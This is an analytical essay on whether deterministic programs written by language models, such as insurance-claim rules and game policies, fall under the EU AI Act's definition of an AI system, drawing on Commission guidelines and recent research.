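# Whether programs written by AI but containing no machine learning fall under AI regulation

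## How an AI model comes to write a program that runs without it

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer programs. A business can ask one for a program that sorts insurance claims or steers a machine, test it, and start using it. The program then runs like any other software, without the model. Laws on artificial intelligence fit such programs badly. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes systems that infer how to reach their outputs from ordinary software that follows rules set by people. A program that follows fixed rules written by a model doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its legal position depends on what exactly the model did.

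### Deciding each case, or writing the rule once

Suppose an insurer wants to pay small claims at once and send the rest to its staff. It could pass every claim to a language model and act on the answer. The model then makes each decision, and it has to run every time a claim arrives. Or the insurer could ask the model once for a program, and get back something like this:

```
if claim_amount < 500 and earlier_claims == 0:
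    decision = "pay"
else:
    decision = "send to staff"
```

The insurer now settles every claim with these four lines, which compare two numbers with two fixed values. If the supplier withdrew the model, the insurer would still settle claims in the same way. The model that wrote the lines is the *generating model*. Once the insurer deploys them, the lines are a *generated program*, meaning a program that an AI model wrote wholly or mainly and that has no learned component running inside it.

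A *learned component* is a part of a system that got its parameters or structure by fitting to data. A neural network is the usual example, since training adjusts its numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs match the data well. A trained decision tree is a much smaller example. An algorithm builds it by finding the questions and cut-offs that best separate good past claims from bad ones. A language model is a very large learned component, so the insurer's first arrangement has a learned component at its centre and the second has none.

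The four lines are also *deterministic*, which means that the same input and stored state give the same output every time. This is separate from whether a program contains machine learning, since a neural network can be deterministic and a program with nothing learned in it can pick numbers at random. The rule is also a *heuristic*, which means that it finds a good enough answer quickly without guaranteeing the best one. The insurer will pay some small claims that a careful reader would have refused, and it accepts this because checking every small claim would cost more.

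### A language model that wrote itself out of the game

Google DeepMind has documented a case in which a language model wrote a complete decision policy, the procedure that chooses the next move from the current state of a game. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) set out to address illegal moves by language models, which accounted for 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash in one chess competition. They first had the model write code that checked its own moves, and then had it write the whole policy. The finished policies use only basic Python and standard libraries, and no language model runs while they play.

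The model wrote a program, the program played the game, and the game returned errors and a score. The model then revised the code using this feedback. The researchers kept the versions in a tree and used a sampling method to choose which one to develop next, sometimes a promising program and sometimes a less explored one. A program that made an illegal move scored 0. Any other program scored 0.5 + 0.5*r*, where *r* is the reward at the end of the game, between 0 and 1, so legal play earned at least 0.5. The search could run for up to 256 rounds per game and took 89.4 on average.

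On 16 one-player games, among them Sudoku, 2048 and Minesweeper, the code earned an average reward of 0.870. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length and choosing every move itself, earned 0.844, and the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro earned 0.707. The code's lead over GPT-5.2 comes from wide margins in three puzzles. GPT-5.2 did better in five games, and the other eight were ties. The comparison is also less reliable because, to save money, the researchers ran that version of GPT-5.2 only five times per game, compared with twenty for the code. The GPT-5.2 experiments cost about $640, while the code cost almost nothing to run. Lou and colleagues did not try whole policies for two-player games, where good play often requires searching through the opponent's possible replies.

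Their Minesweeper program is an example of such a policy. It opens near the centre of the board, then works out from the revealed numbers which squares must be safe and which must hold mines. When it can deduce nothing more, it uses a heuristic that estimates the risk of each remaining square by averaging what the neighbouring clues imply, and opens the square with the lowest estimate. If several squares are equally good, it picks one at random. The program therefore contains no model but is still not deterministic unless someone fixes the random numbers in advance.

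Researchers have since applied the method beyond puzzles. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, the source code of simulated environments and let it write and revise policies. With feedback from the simulator, these policies beat a standard reinforcement learning method, which trains a neural network by trial and error, in 15 of 16 tasks. One policy for the battle game StarCraft makes a unit retreat when the nearest visible enemy of a certain type comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 just after the unit has attacked. The policies did worse at fine motor control. On simulated walking and running tasks, policies written using only recorded data averaged 59.9 points, against 80.6 for the best conventional method.

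### Why people take the model out

The most obvious reason to have a model write a program is to save money. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which comes largely from a company called XY.AI Labs, compares calling a model for every transaction with running code that the model wrote once. The test used 400 well-defined requests to turn a sentence into the right software command. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, the word fragments by which suppliers bill, while calling the model took 552 tokens per transaction. The code therefore used fewer tokens overall after about 17 transactions. At a million transactions a month, the researchers estimated the total cost at $555 with the code and $22,000 with the model. But on scanned invoices with poor text and varying layouts, a version with no model got only 20.3% of the key fields right, compared with 80% for the model.

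Speed matters most when a program controls something that moves. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write controllers for Atari video games. A finished controller picked an action in 11.4 microseconds, while a language model that chose each action itself needed 1.29 seconds, which is too slow for a game running in real time.

Then there is repeatability. Language models normally pick each next token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, and at zero the model should always take the most probable token. Even at zero, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial services can answer the same prompt differently. Suppliers also change their models. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, put the same construction insurance questions to GPT-5.4 in March and April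 2026, and its accuracy moved from 96.6% to 100% with no change in the model's name. That was an improvement, but it came without notice, and a firm that has told its regulator how accurate its system is would want to know. (The three work for Aethis, which builds a rule engine as the alternative.)

The last reason is that people can inspect the program. An analyst can read, test and correct code, as *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) argues, and any error left after validation is a programming error that someone can find. This is plainly true of a four-line program but less true of long ones, and models tend to write tangled code. In Trooskens and colleagues' study, model-written code averaged 23.8 on a standard measure of the number of separate paths through a program, compared with 8 for human code. A bad rule in a deterministic program also gives the same bad answer to everyone it covers.

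### Where the rule came from

Nobody who reads the four lines about insurance claims can tell where the figure of 500 came from. Perhaps the insurer's manual fixed it, and the model only put the manual into Python. Rules of this sort are *transcribed rules*: a person specified them and the model turned them into code. Trooskens and colleagues print an example from health insurance, a test for whether to cover a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and weight loss. The written specification approves patients with type 2 diabetes. It approves others only if their body mass index is at least 30 and earlier treatments have failed, and it refuses the rest. The Python code applies the same conditions in the same order. (A language model still runs earlier in that workflow, to pull the facts out of the patient's notes, so the system as a whole keeps a learned component even though the coverage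 rule has none.)

When the source is a statute, it is harder to tell whether a model has only transcribed it, because legal texts need interpretation. In Aethis's system, a language model drafts rules from legal texts, and a deterministic engine then applies them in under a millisecond. Wherever the model resolves an ambiguity that no person noticed, it has added its own interpretation to the rules. Simpson and colleagues rely on test cases validated by subject experts to catch this.

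The insurer might instead have asked for a sensible rule for paying small claims quickly, and the model would have supplied the 500. In *model-chosen rules* like this one, a person states only a goal and the model selects the content. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) describes a minimal version, in which the prompt names the thing to predict, the available features and a maximum depth, and the model draws on general knowledge to return a complete tree with cut-offs. Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025), in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, had the model follow the steps of a standard tree-building algorithm and supply the probabilities that the algorithm would normally calculate from data. Such a tree looks just like one fitted to a dataset, but its cut-offs are based on what the model learned during its own training.

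*Search-derived rules* come from generating many candidate programs, scoring them on data or in a simulator, and keeping the best. The insurer's rule could have come about this way, if the model wrote hundreds of candidate rules, the insurer's computers tested each on past claims, and the one with 500 scored highest. DeepMind's game policies are another example. Ahmed and colleagues show one step of such a search in the table-tennis game Pong. An early controller steered the paddle towards the ball's current position, always arrived late, and scored −8. After receiving a record of that game, the model changed the target to where the ball would be five time steps later and reduced the margin of error from 8 pixels to 4. The next game ended at +18. Most revisions were less successful, since 72% of the Atari games in the study scored below the best program already found in the same run.

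Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to people in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*. They asked GPT-5.2 for batches of 30 rules that predict which startup founders will succeed, and ran each rule over 4,500 founders' records. They kept a rule only if it matched between 1% and 50% of the founders and those it matched succeeded more often than average, by a statistically significant margin. They kept 19 of the first 30 rules. One rule the model wrote looks for founders who have both a degree from a top-50 university and an earlier company sale or stock market listing.

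Mahesh and colleagues then added something that is easy to miss. They combined the surviving rules with a logistic regression, a statistical model that learns from data how much weight each rule deserves. That is a learned component. Ahmed and colleagues did something similar for simulated robots, where the controller has the form

$$\text{action} = \text{clip}\big(W\,\phi(o,t),\ a_{\min},\ a_{\max}\big)$$

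Here *o* is the robot's sensor readings and *t* is the time. The language model wrote φ, a list of short formulas that turn these into useful quantities. An automatic search then fitted *W*, the table of numbers that converts those quantities into motor commands, and the clip keeps the commands within the motors' limits. Some of Zhang and colleagues' policies also contain a regression fitted to recorded data. In each case a language model wrote the code and no language model runs afterwards, but these are not generated programs in the strict sense because they contain fitted numbers. Checking only whether the deployed system contains a language model would miss those numbers.

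Even a search-derived rule with no fitted numbers is similar to a learned component, because it was kept for its score on data. One program can also contain parts of different kinds. DeepMind's Minesweeper policy was found by search, but it assumes that the board has ten mines, and the only explanation in the code is a comment that this is a common setup.

"Transcribed", "model-chosen" and "search-derived" describe how a rule came about. They are not legal categories and the AI Act does not use them, and labelling a program with one does not settle whether the Act applies.

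### Why classification comes before every other question

Most AI statutes attach their duties to an "AI system", so their rules on risk and safeguards do not apply to a program that is not one. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg et al., 2024) interprets the EU AI Act as excluding traditional rule-based systems written by people, even complex ones in high-risk uses. The guide predates the European Commission's guidance on the definition of an AI system, and it notes that some legal scholars want the Act to have a broader scope.

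Their example is a program that decides which refugees receive asylum. The Act covers the program if it learned its method from data, but not if it applies rules that people defined, even though the applicant has just as much at stake. A language model could instead choose the criteria and write them as fixed code. Nothing in the running program would have learned from past cases, and no official would have defined its rules. Someone would have to decide whether that program is an AI system before anyone could say which of the Act's duties apply to it.

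## Establishing what was built and where the system ends

What people call a program is a poor basis for classifying it. A supplier might call the asylum program a rules engine while the officials who use it call it "the AI", and a lawyer can't learn from either name what runs when an applicant's file arrives. Somebody has to find out which parts run at that moment, whether any of them calls a model, whether any numbers or branches were fitted to data, and how the developers arrived at the code. Checking in that order saves work because finding a live model immediately establishes that the system has a learned component, while the history of the code can take much longer to piece together.

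### What runs when a decision is made

An investigator can follow one real case from the arrival of the data to the outcome and list everything that handles it. For the insurer, this means the four lines that settle small claims, the web form, the database that counts earlier claims, the settings file if it holds the figure of 500, and every outside service the program calls. Suppose the insurer adds a condition, `fraud_score < 30`, and buys the score from another company. The condition is ordinary code, but if the other company computes the score with a neural network, a learned component outside the insurer's own systems now helps to decide every claim.

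Finding model calls is partly a matter of searching the code for suppliers' names, access keys, machine learning libraries and stored model files. It also helps to cut the program off from the network and run past cases through it. If it still settles them all, it did not need an outside model for those cases. It could still be running a model stored on the same machine, though, and the past cases might not include the ones that matter. An easy call to miss is one in a fallback path, the code that takes over when the normal route fails:

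```
try:
    decision = apply_rules(claim)
except MissingInformation:
    decision = ask_language_model(claim)
```

A reviewer who tests only complete claims will wrongly report that the program contains no model, because complete claims never reach the last line. The mistake tends to show up in other ways, perhaps as a small monthly bill from a model supplier, a few decisions that take a second when the rest are almost instant, or different answers when someone enters the same incomplete claim twice. The insurer could remove the model by replacing that line with one that sends incomplete claims to its staff. As long as the last line stays, the deployed system includes a language model, and the Act's definition of an AI system has no exception for models that run rarely.

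### Learned components that look like ordinary code

A program can come through all these checks and still contain a neural network. A small network computes its output *y* from its inputs *x* like this:

$$y = W_2\,\max(0,\; W_1x + b_1) + b_2$$

The two *W*s and two *b*s are tables of numbers set by training, and the max replaces any negative value with zero. A network with ten inputs, sixteen units in the middle and one output has 193 of these numbers, which stop changing when training ends. To run networks on cheap chips, engineers use conversion tools that print the numbers into a file in C, a common programming language, together with the instructions for multiplying and adding them. The compiled file is deterministic, needs no machine learning library and contacts no outside service. It contains a learned component because training set all 193 numbers, even though it is accurate to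 call the file "only code". A generated program could also hold 193 constants that nobody fitted to data, such as repair prices that the model copied from the insurer's price list.

Decision trees are harder to spot because people can read them. Standard software can export a trained tree as if-then statements, and one that an algorithm had fitted to the insurer's past claims might come out like this:

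```
if claim_amount <= 487.5 and earlier_claims <= 0.5:
    decision = "pay"
else:
    decision = "send to staff"
```

The odd numbers in this code are a clue that it was exported from a decision tree fitted to data. Common tree-building algorithms put a cut-off halfway between two neighbouring values in the data, which is why this code compares the number of claims, always a whole number, with 0.5. A person or a language model would more likely have checked whether the number was zero. But if a developer tidied up the conditions and rounded 487.5 to 500, the exported tree would match the generated program word for word, even though only the tree's structure was fitted to past claims. If the past claims are still available, an analyst can fit a new tree and see whether similar cut-offs come back, though a match could be a coincidence.

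Rules found by search are even harder to classify. Suppose a language model wrote one rule with a blank for the amount, and the insurer's computers tried every value from 100 to 1,000 on past claims and kept the one that performed best. The insurer has then fitted a parameter to data, even though a language model wrote the rest of the rule. If the model instead wrote a few dozen different rules with their numbers already filled in, the insurer used the data only to choose among finished programs. "Found by search" describes both cases, so the investigator should record what varied between candidates.

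### Recovering the production record

To separate these cases, an investigator needs the *production record*, the evidence of how people and models arrived at the code. Its main parts are these:

| What to recover | Where to look | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and attached documents | Chat histories, logs of the coding tool | Whether a person specified the rule or only stated a goal |
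| Data the model could see | Attachments, files that a coding agent opened | Whether past cases influenced the rule |
| Scoring function and rejected candidates | Test scripts, experiment logs | Whether a search chose the rule, and what the search rewarded |
| Human edits | Version history | Whether people changed the rules or only the layout |
| Who chose each threshold | Approvals, meeting notes, comments in the code | Whether somebody decided on a number or only accepted it |

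The scoring function is worth finding because it helps explain the 500. If the insurer scored candidate rules by how often they agreed with its staff's past decisions, the 500 reflects the habits of those staff, including their mistakes. If it scored them by money saved, the 500 reflects the cost of checking. The record should also distinguish a manager who picked 500 from one who saw 500 in the model's draft and did not object, since both may have signed the same approval form.

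The prompt is easily lost when a developer asks for a program in a chat window, copies the answer into a file and closes the window. The version history then contains the entire program as a single change, and nobody can later say why a limit in the code was set to 500. Running the prompt again will not replace the lost record, even if the developer remembers the wording, because the model may answer differently. Asking the model why it chose 500 doesn't help either, because without the saved conversation it can only produce a new explanation, which may be unrelated to how it arrived at the number.

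Without the prompt, the insurer cannot prove that a rule came from its own manual. It may still have indirect evidence, such as an older copy of the manual that contains the same figure. That would show that the rule existed before the program did, which is most of what the insurer needs.

There is also a legal reason to keep the record. The AI Act places its heaviest duties short of a ban on high-risk AI systems, which are classified by their purpose or their role in a regulated product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider is responsible for assessing whether its system is high-risk, and the authorities supervise. The provider is the party that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Some AI systems with a listed high-risk purpose can be exempt because they do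 only a minor task. Before release, a provider that relies on this exemption must document the system's purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk and which ground for exemption applies. It must also explain why the system does no profiling, which means evaluating people's personal characteristics by automated means. The authorities can ask for this document at any time.

That duty covers only AI systems, so a firm that decides its program is not one does not have to prepare such a document. If an authority later disagrees, the firm will have to explain how it made the program, and it may no longer have the chat history.

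### When several parts count as one system

An AI system usually includes more than a model. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an AI agent will typically be an AI system because it has both a model and an interface, which is a system component. Ordinary code around a model can therefore be part of an AI system even if the code itself contains no machine learning.

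The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 cover systems made up of several parts. If several AI systems form part of a more complex one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission would treat the whole configuration as a single AI system when classifying it. Its stated aim is to stop firms from avoiding the high-risk rules through system design, so "split architectures are assessed as a whole". The same principle applies to agentic systems, whose parts coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* that the principle also governs the exemptions.

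Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to read applicants' letters and enter their income and household size in a form. A generated program then compares these figures with fixed limits and recommends an award. Turning free text into structured data is one of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task, so the language model might be exempt if the office used it alone. But here its output feeds straight into the recommendation, and if it misreads an income, the program will recommend the wrong award. The European Commission would allow the exemption only for functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The language model does not meet these conditions, so the office would have to assess both parts together.

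The passage begins with "several AI systems", and the benefits office may have only one, since the generated program might not be an AI system in its own right. This probably makes no difference, because the Commission then refers to components and modules of an AI system. The program that turns the model's figures into a recommendation is a component on any ordinary reading. Having a caseworker sign each decision would not change the classification either, because human involvement does not alter the system's purpose.

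The result would be different if the model only converted scanned letters into text, put them in fixed folders and marked exact duplicates, while a caseworker read the letters and typed in the income. The Commission gives almost the same example for visa files and accepts that such a system could be exempt, provided it does not rank documents, hide them or label some as more useful. The model would then be separable from the decision, and nobody could classify the generated program on the basis of the model next to it.

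### Whether the generating model is part of the system

The asylum program is a harder case. Suppose a language model chose the criteria in March and wrote them as code, which officials have used since then without the model. The Act lists some uses in asylum as high-risk. If the model and the program were one system with a split architecture, the officials would be using a high-risk AI system.

The wording suggests otherwise. The Commission refers to joint outputs and to components that "coordinate and interact through linked actions". The model produced a file of code in March, and it produces nothing when an application arrives. The law firm Arthur Cox likewise describes the principle as extending to interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions. The passage also concerns which AI systems are high-risk, so it applies only to a program that is already an AI system. The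 Commission says explicitly in the general part of the draft that a system must first meet the Act's definition of an AI system, and that not every automated decision-making system does.

An authority could make two arguments for including the model. First, the passage is meant to prevent avoidance by design, and a model that chose the criteria has influenced every decision far more than one that sorts letters into folders. Second, the draft leaves AI components out of the high-risk category if they are separable, put into service independently and do not contribute to a high-risk purpose, and a model that wrote asylum criteria arguably did contribute to one. But a component that falls outside this exclusion is not automatically part of the system. Otherwise every coding assistant that helped write any piece of a high-risk system would belong to it, and nothing in the passage suggests that.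 The better reading is that the principle covers parts that work on cases together, not a model that finished its work before the first case. Whether the asylum program is an AI system because of how the model produced it is a separate question that depends on the definition.

Whether the model takes part in individual cases matters more than how much time passes between writing and running the code. Suppose an agent reads each asylum application, writes a short program for that applicant, runs it and throws it away. No model is running while the program executes, but a model has contributed to every decision, and its linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The principle would cover that arrangement. A regeneration loop, in which a model repeatedly rewrites deployed rules in response to results, falls between this agent and the model that stopped in March.

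The Commission could still settle the point in its final text. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act help desk. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission has already missed a deadline of 2 February, according to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the guidelines a draft on 12 November. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects the authorities to start from the Commission's reading, and advises any firm that departs from it to keep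 a record of its reasons.

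## Testing the program against the EU definition of an AI system

Whether the asylum program is an AI system depends on the definition in Article 3(1) of the Act. An AI system must run on a machine and be designed to work with some autonomy, and it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It must also have an objective, explicit or implicit, for which it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An output can be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content, and it must be able to affect something in the physical world or a virtual one. This definition has applied since 2 February 2025. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the definition; in the amending text in *AI Act Documents*, the changes to Article 3 start at point 14.

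The main guide to the definition is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines, which are not binding, split the definition into seven elements and warn against applying it mechanically.

### Six elements that decide little

The insurer's four lines easily meet most of the elements. They run on a computer, so they are machine-based. "Pay" is a decision because the insurer acts on it without asking anyone. If a member of staff had to confirm each payment, it would be a recommendation, which also counts. The payment influences the world outside the program. The code states no objective, but the Commission accepts implicit objectives deducible from a system's behaviour, and these lines are clearly there to settle small claims cheaply. The program does not adapt after deployment, but the word "may" in the article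 makes adaptation optional.

Autonomy means some independence from human involvement, according to Recital 12, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles. The Commission excludes only systems that work entirely under manual control. A program that waits for someone to type in the data still has enough autonomy if it produces the output by itself, as the insurer's does. Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"* objects that most computer programs run automatically once someone has written them, and gives Microsoft Word as an example.

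The guidelines also describe an autonomous system as one whose output no human has "explicitly and exactly specified", which could make the autonomy requirement harder to meet. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026), if this phrase excludes programs that apply human-made rules, autonomy would mean almost the same as inference. If it does not exclude them, autonomy means little more than automation and cannot separate AI from other software. On both interpretations, inference determines whether a program meets the definition.

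Neither the definition guidelines nor the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act discusses programs that an AI model wrote. The Commission and national regulators also appear to have made no public statement about such programs. A firm therefore has to work from the general wording, which supports two readings.

### Inference by the running program

On the first reading, the deployed program must itself infer when a case arrives. The grammar of Article 3(1) favours this reading, because the subject of "infers" is the system, the verb is in the present tense, and the system infers from "the input it receives". The insurer's program receives claims, not the prompt, which went to a language model before the program existed. When a claim comes in, the four lines do not work out how to reach an answer, because that has already been done. Recital 12 can help to interpret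 the article but, as a recital, cannot override it.

A second argument is that the program is the output of an AI system, not an AI system itself. The tool that writes the code is usually an AI system. Mistral AI's *Vibe Code*, a notice about the French company's coding product, classes the product as an AI system that is not high-risk. The code such a tool writes is presumably "content", one of the outputs listed in Article 3(1). The definition distinguishes a system from its outputs, so a program is no more an AI system because a coding tool wrote it than a poem is because a chatbot wrote it. On this view, inference took place in the coding tool, which is a different system from the insurer's.

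The Commission closes by telling readers to judge a system by its "specific architecture and functionality", which also supports this reading. The four lines would have the same architecture and functionality if a clerk had typed them.

Some generated programs may be AI systems even on this reading. Recital 12 says that inference can be enabled by machine learning or by logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which "infer from encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task to be solved". The Commission's examples of the second group include deductive engines, expert systems, and search and optimisation methods, none of which needs a learned component. DeepMind's Minesweeper policy works out which squares are safe on each board. That is arguably inference by the running program, although the exclusions for ordinary software might still take it out of the Act. The guidelines assume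 that human experts supplied the knowledge in such systems, whereas a model supplied it here, but the recital requires only that the knowledge be "encoded".

The insurer's four lines do nothing comparable. At most, they infer in a thin sense, by applying a rule to a fact and drawing a conclusion. That fits the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard cited in the guidelines, which defines inference as reasoning from known premises and allows a premise to be a fact or a rule. But a parking meter that turns coins into minutes would also fit that definition, so the definition can't separate AI from other software.

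### Inference during the building phase

On the second reading, it is enough that inference took place while the system was being built. Under Recital 12, the capability to infer covers both the process of obtaining outputs and a capability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". A program is an algorithm in written form, so if the insurer asks a language model for a sensible rule for small claims and it returns the four lines, the model has derived an algorithm from an input. The recital's wording is "inputs or data", so on its face a prompt could be enough even if the model was given no past claims.

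The definition guidelines develop this into a general approach, in four steps:

1. Paragraph 10 divides a system's life into a *building phase* before deployment and a *use phase* after it, and says that an element of the definition may appear in one phase and be absent from the other.
2. Paragraph 28 assigns the two halves of the recital to these phases. Obtaining outputs belongs mainly to the use phase, and deriving models or algorithms mainly to the building phase.
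3. Paragraph 29 says that to infer *how to* generate outputs is broader than to derive an output from a given input, and that the phrase "should be understood as referring to the building phase".
4. Paragraphs 30 and 31 connect this to techniques, since the recital speaks of those that enable inference "while building an AI system".

Together, these steps allow an AI system to do all its inferring before deployment and then run as fixed code. A generated program fits the pattern in paragraph 10 well, with its inference in the building phase and its autonomy, outputs and influence in the use phase. *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2025), a paper for data protection officers, also treats inference as covering both phases. It says that a system trained at the start can still be an AI system even if it has not adapted since.

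The Commission took the two phases from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose member countries approved a revised definition of an AI system in November 2023. The OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on it the following March. The memorandum clarifies the OECD's recommendation and has no force in EU law, but it is relevant background because, under Recital 12, the Act's definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations.

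The second reading also has weaknesses. Paragraph 29 is badly drafted, because it says that a system "derives outputs" through AI techniques in the building phase, when a system normally has no outputs yet. The examples that follow are nearly all of machine learning, where developers train a model and then deploy that same model, so the Commission probably did not have in mind one AI system writing another program. Paragraph 29 also describes the system itself as deriving outputs, but the insurer's program derived nothing during the building phase and was itself derived by the model.

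The Act's purpose helps only a little in deciding what counts as an AI system. The asylum program could do just as much harm if officials had written its criteria, but the Act would not cover it then, so harm alone can't determine whether a program is an AI system.

### What a trained decision tree does to the argument

A decision tree fitted to past claims raises the same question of what does the inferring, yet few people doubt that it can be an AI system. The tree-building algorithm finishes its work before deployment. The tree itself did not derive anything, and in use it only compares a claim with fixed values. If fixed code cannot infer, then neither can this tree, nor can a neural network once an engineer has copied its trained weights into a C file.

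That is hard to reconcile with the guidelines. Their first example of machine learning is a spam filter that learns from emails people have labelled and then sorts new ones. Nothing in the example requires the filter to keep learning, so a strict version of the first reading would exclude much of what the Commission plainly regards as AI.

A defender of the first reading could soften it to say that a running program infers if it handles sufficiently complex relationships between its inputs. The Commission does say that AI systems can handle complex patterns better than other software. This version would still count the spam filter as inferring, but not the insurer's four lines. It would also exclude a small decision tree, although Poretschkin and Naeven treat tree learning as a clear case of the capability to infer. The word "infers" also contains no measure of complexity. If the Act has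 a complexity threshold, it comes from the exclusions for ordinary software.

So the second reading is better, and a fixed program can be an AI system because of how it was made. Having a language model write a program differs from fitting a decision tree in two ways, and the remaining question is whether it is still similar enough for the program to count too.

The more important difference is that past claims determined the tree's cut-offs, whereas a language model asked for a sensible rule sees no claims. It draws instead on text it learned from long before anyone had this insurer's goal in mind. Recital 12 describes machine learning as learning "from data how to achieve certain objectives", and it is a stretch to say that the model learned from that text how to achieve the insurer's objective. The recital's phrase about deriving algorithms "from inputs" fits better, so the case for covering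 model-chosen rules depends heavily on that phrase.

The other difference is that the language model is a separate product, usually from another company. This matters less than it might seem, because developers also get their tree-building software from other people. The tree is that software's output just as the four lines are a language model's output, yet nobody concludes that the tree is only "content". The comparison with the poem also fails, because a poem does not take in claims and return decisions.

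The difference about data largely disappears when the rules come from a search. The Commission describes reinforcement learning as trial and error in which a system refines its strategy using feedback from its environment. DeepMind's language model also revised its game policies in response to errors and scores. It changed lines of code, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning changes the numbers in a network, but feedback from the task shaped the strategy in both cases.

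Transcribed rules fall outside the definition because Article 3(1) requires inference about *how to generate outputs*. In the health insurance example, the written specification already set the conditions for approving a patient for a GLP-1 drug. The model had to infer how to express those conditions in Python, but it didn't change the method for reaching a decision.

### Placing the three kinds of rules on a scale

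Poretschkin and Naeven, who work at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, have tried to make the idea of inference more precise. They ask how far data shaped the *input-output mapping*, the rule that takes a system from what it receives to what it returns. In their view a system can infer if data at least partly shaped the form of this mapping and human developers did not fully specify it in advance. They distinguish five levels:

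| Level | What the data do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since people fix the whole mapping in advance | Hard-coded rules |
| 1 | Set the numbers in a fixed formula | Linear and logistic regression |
| 2 | Choose among structures that people specified in advance | Automatic choice of which factors to include |
| 3 | Build the structure of the mapping | Decision trees and rule learning (3a), nearest-neighbour methods (3b) |
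| 4 | Also build the features on which the mapping works | Deep neural networks, large language models |

A Level 1 system might have the form

$$h(x) = ax^2 + bx + c$$

where people chose the quadratic formula and data supply only *a*, *b* and *c*. At Level 3a, the result is explicit, so a person can read it, but nobody wrote down its structure beforehand. Poretschkin and Naeven regard Level 0 as certainly outside the Act's definition, and Levels 3 and 4 as having the capability to infer. They leave Levels 1 and 2 open, partly because they find the Commission's remarks on regression confusing.

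They tested the scale by building two credit scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard gives points for facts such as income and adds them up. For the first card, a tree-building algorithm divided each fact into bands, and another automatic procedure chose which facts to use. For the second, people set the bands after studying tables of past defaults, then chose the facts using a standard statistical measure. Both cards used logistic regression to set the points. The first card is at Level 3a, because an algorithm derived its bands from data, and the second is at Level 1.

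The two cards performed almost equally well. The chance that a card ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter, a common measure of performance, was 0.8517 for the first and 0.8502 for the second. Both cards also divided the number of payments between 30 and 59 days late into the same three bands, with points of 8, −13 and −28 on one card and 8, −14 and −29 on the other. A customer could not tell from those rows which card an algorithm had structured. Yet in Poretschkin and Naeven's view, the first card has the capability to infer, while the second may not. This supports the second reading, since a test of the running scorecard alone would miss the difference.

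The scale covers only learning systems. Poretschkin and Naeven set aside the logic- and knowledge-based approaches in Recital 12 and do not discuss programs that language models write, so placing such programs on the scale extends their work.

Transcribed rules belong at Level 0, even when a language model, which is at Level 4, wrote the code. Poretschkin and Naeven assign a system the level of its highest-level component, but they count a component only for what it contributes to the final mapping. If a person specified the mapping and the model turned it into code, the model contributed nothing to the mapping and does not raise the program's level.

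Rules found by search fall at different levels, depending on what the search could change. If the search only tries different values for one number in an otherwise fixed rule, the data determine that number, so the rule is at Level 1 and contains a learned component. If the search chooses among a few dozen finished rules, the process is close to Level 2, although a model wrote the list of options, which people normally write at Level 2. DeepMind's search is closest to Level 3a, because the model kept writing new structures in response to the scores.

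The border between selection and construction depends partly on how many options there are. Poretschkin and Naeven imagine cutting a range from 0 to 100 into bands at whole numbers. With *k* cuts there are

$$\binom{99}{k}$$

possible results, which comes to 99 for one cut and 4,851 for two. They would not place such small searches at Level 3. With ten cuts there are about 15.6 trillion results, too many for anyone to have considered in advance, and data effectively build the structure. The number of programs that a language model could write for a game is vastly larger still.

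Model-chosen rules are the hardest to place. If only data about the task count, they resemble Level 0, since no past claims influenced the figure of 500. But Level 0 also requires human designers to have specified the whole mapping, and here they specified none of it. If the language model's training data also count, the four lines resemble Level 3a, because a model trained on data produced a readable structure that nobody had specified. The scale provides no way to decide between the two levels, because it rests on the assumption that any rule not made by people comes from data about the task.

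People can also change a program's level by editing it after the model has finished. In the scorecard example, an expert who merges two similar bands leaves the algorithm's structure in place, and the card stays at Level 3a. An expert who discards all the algorithm's bands and sets new ones "destroys the capability to infer". By analogy, a manager at the insurer who changes 500 to 450 has adjusted the model's rule, while one who studies the costs and writes new conditions has replaced it, even if the model then writes the code for them.

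### The objection that most new software would become AI

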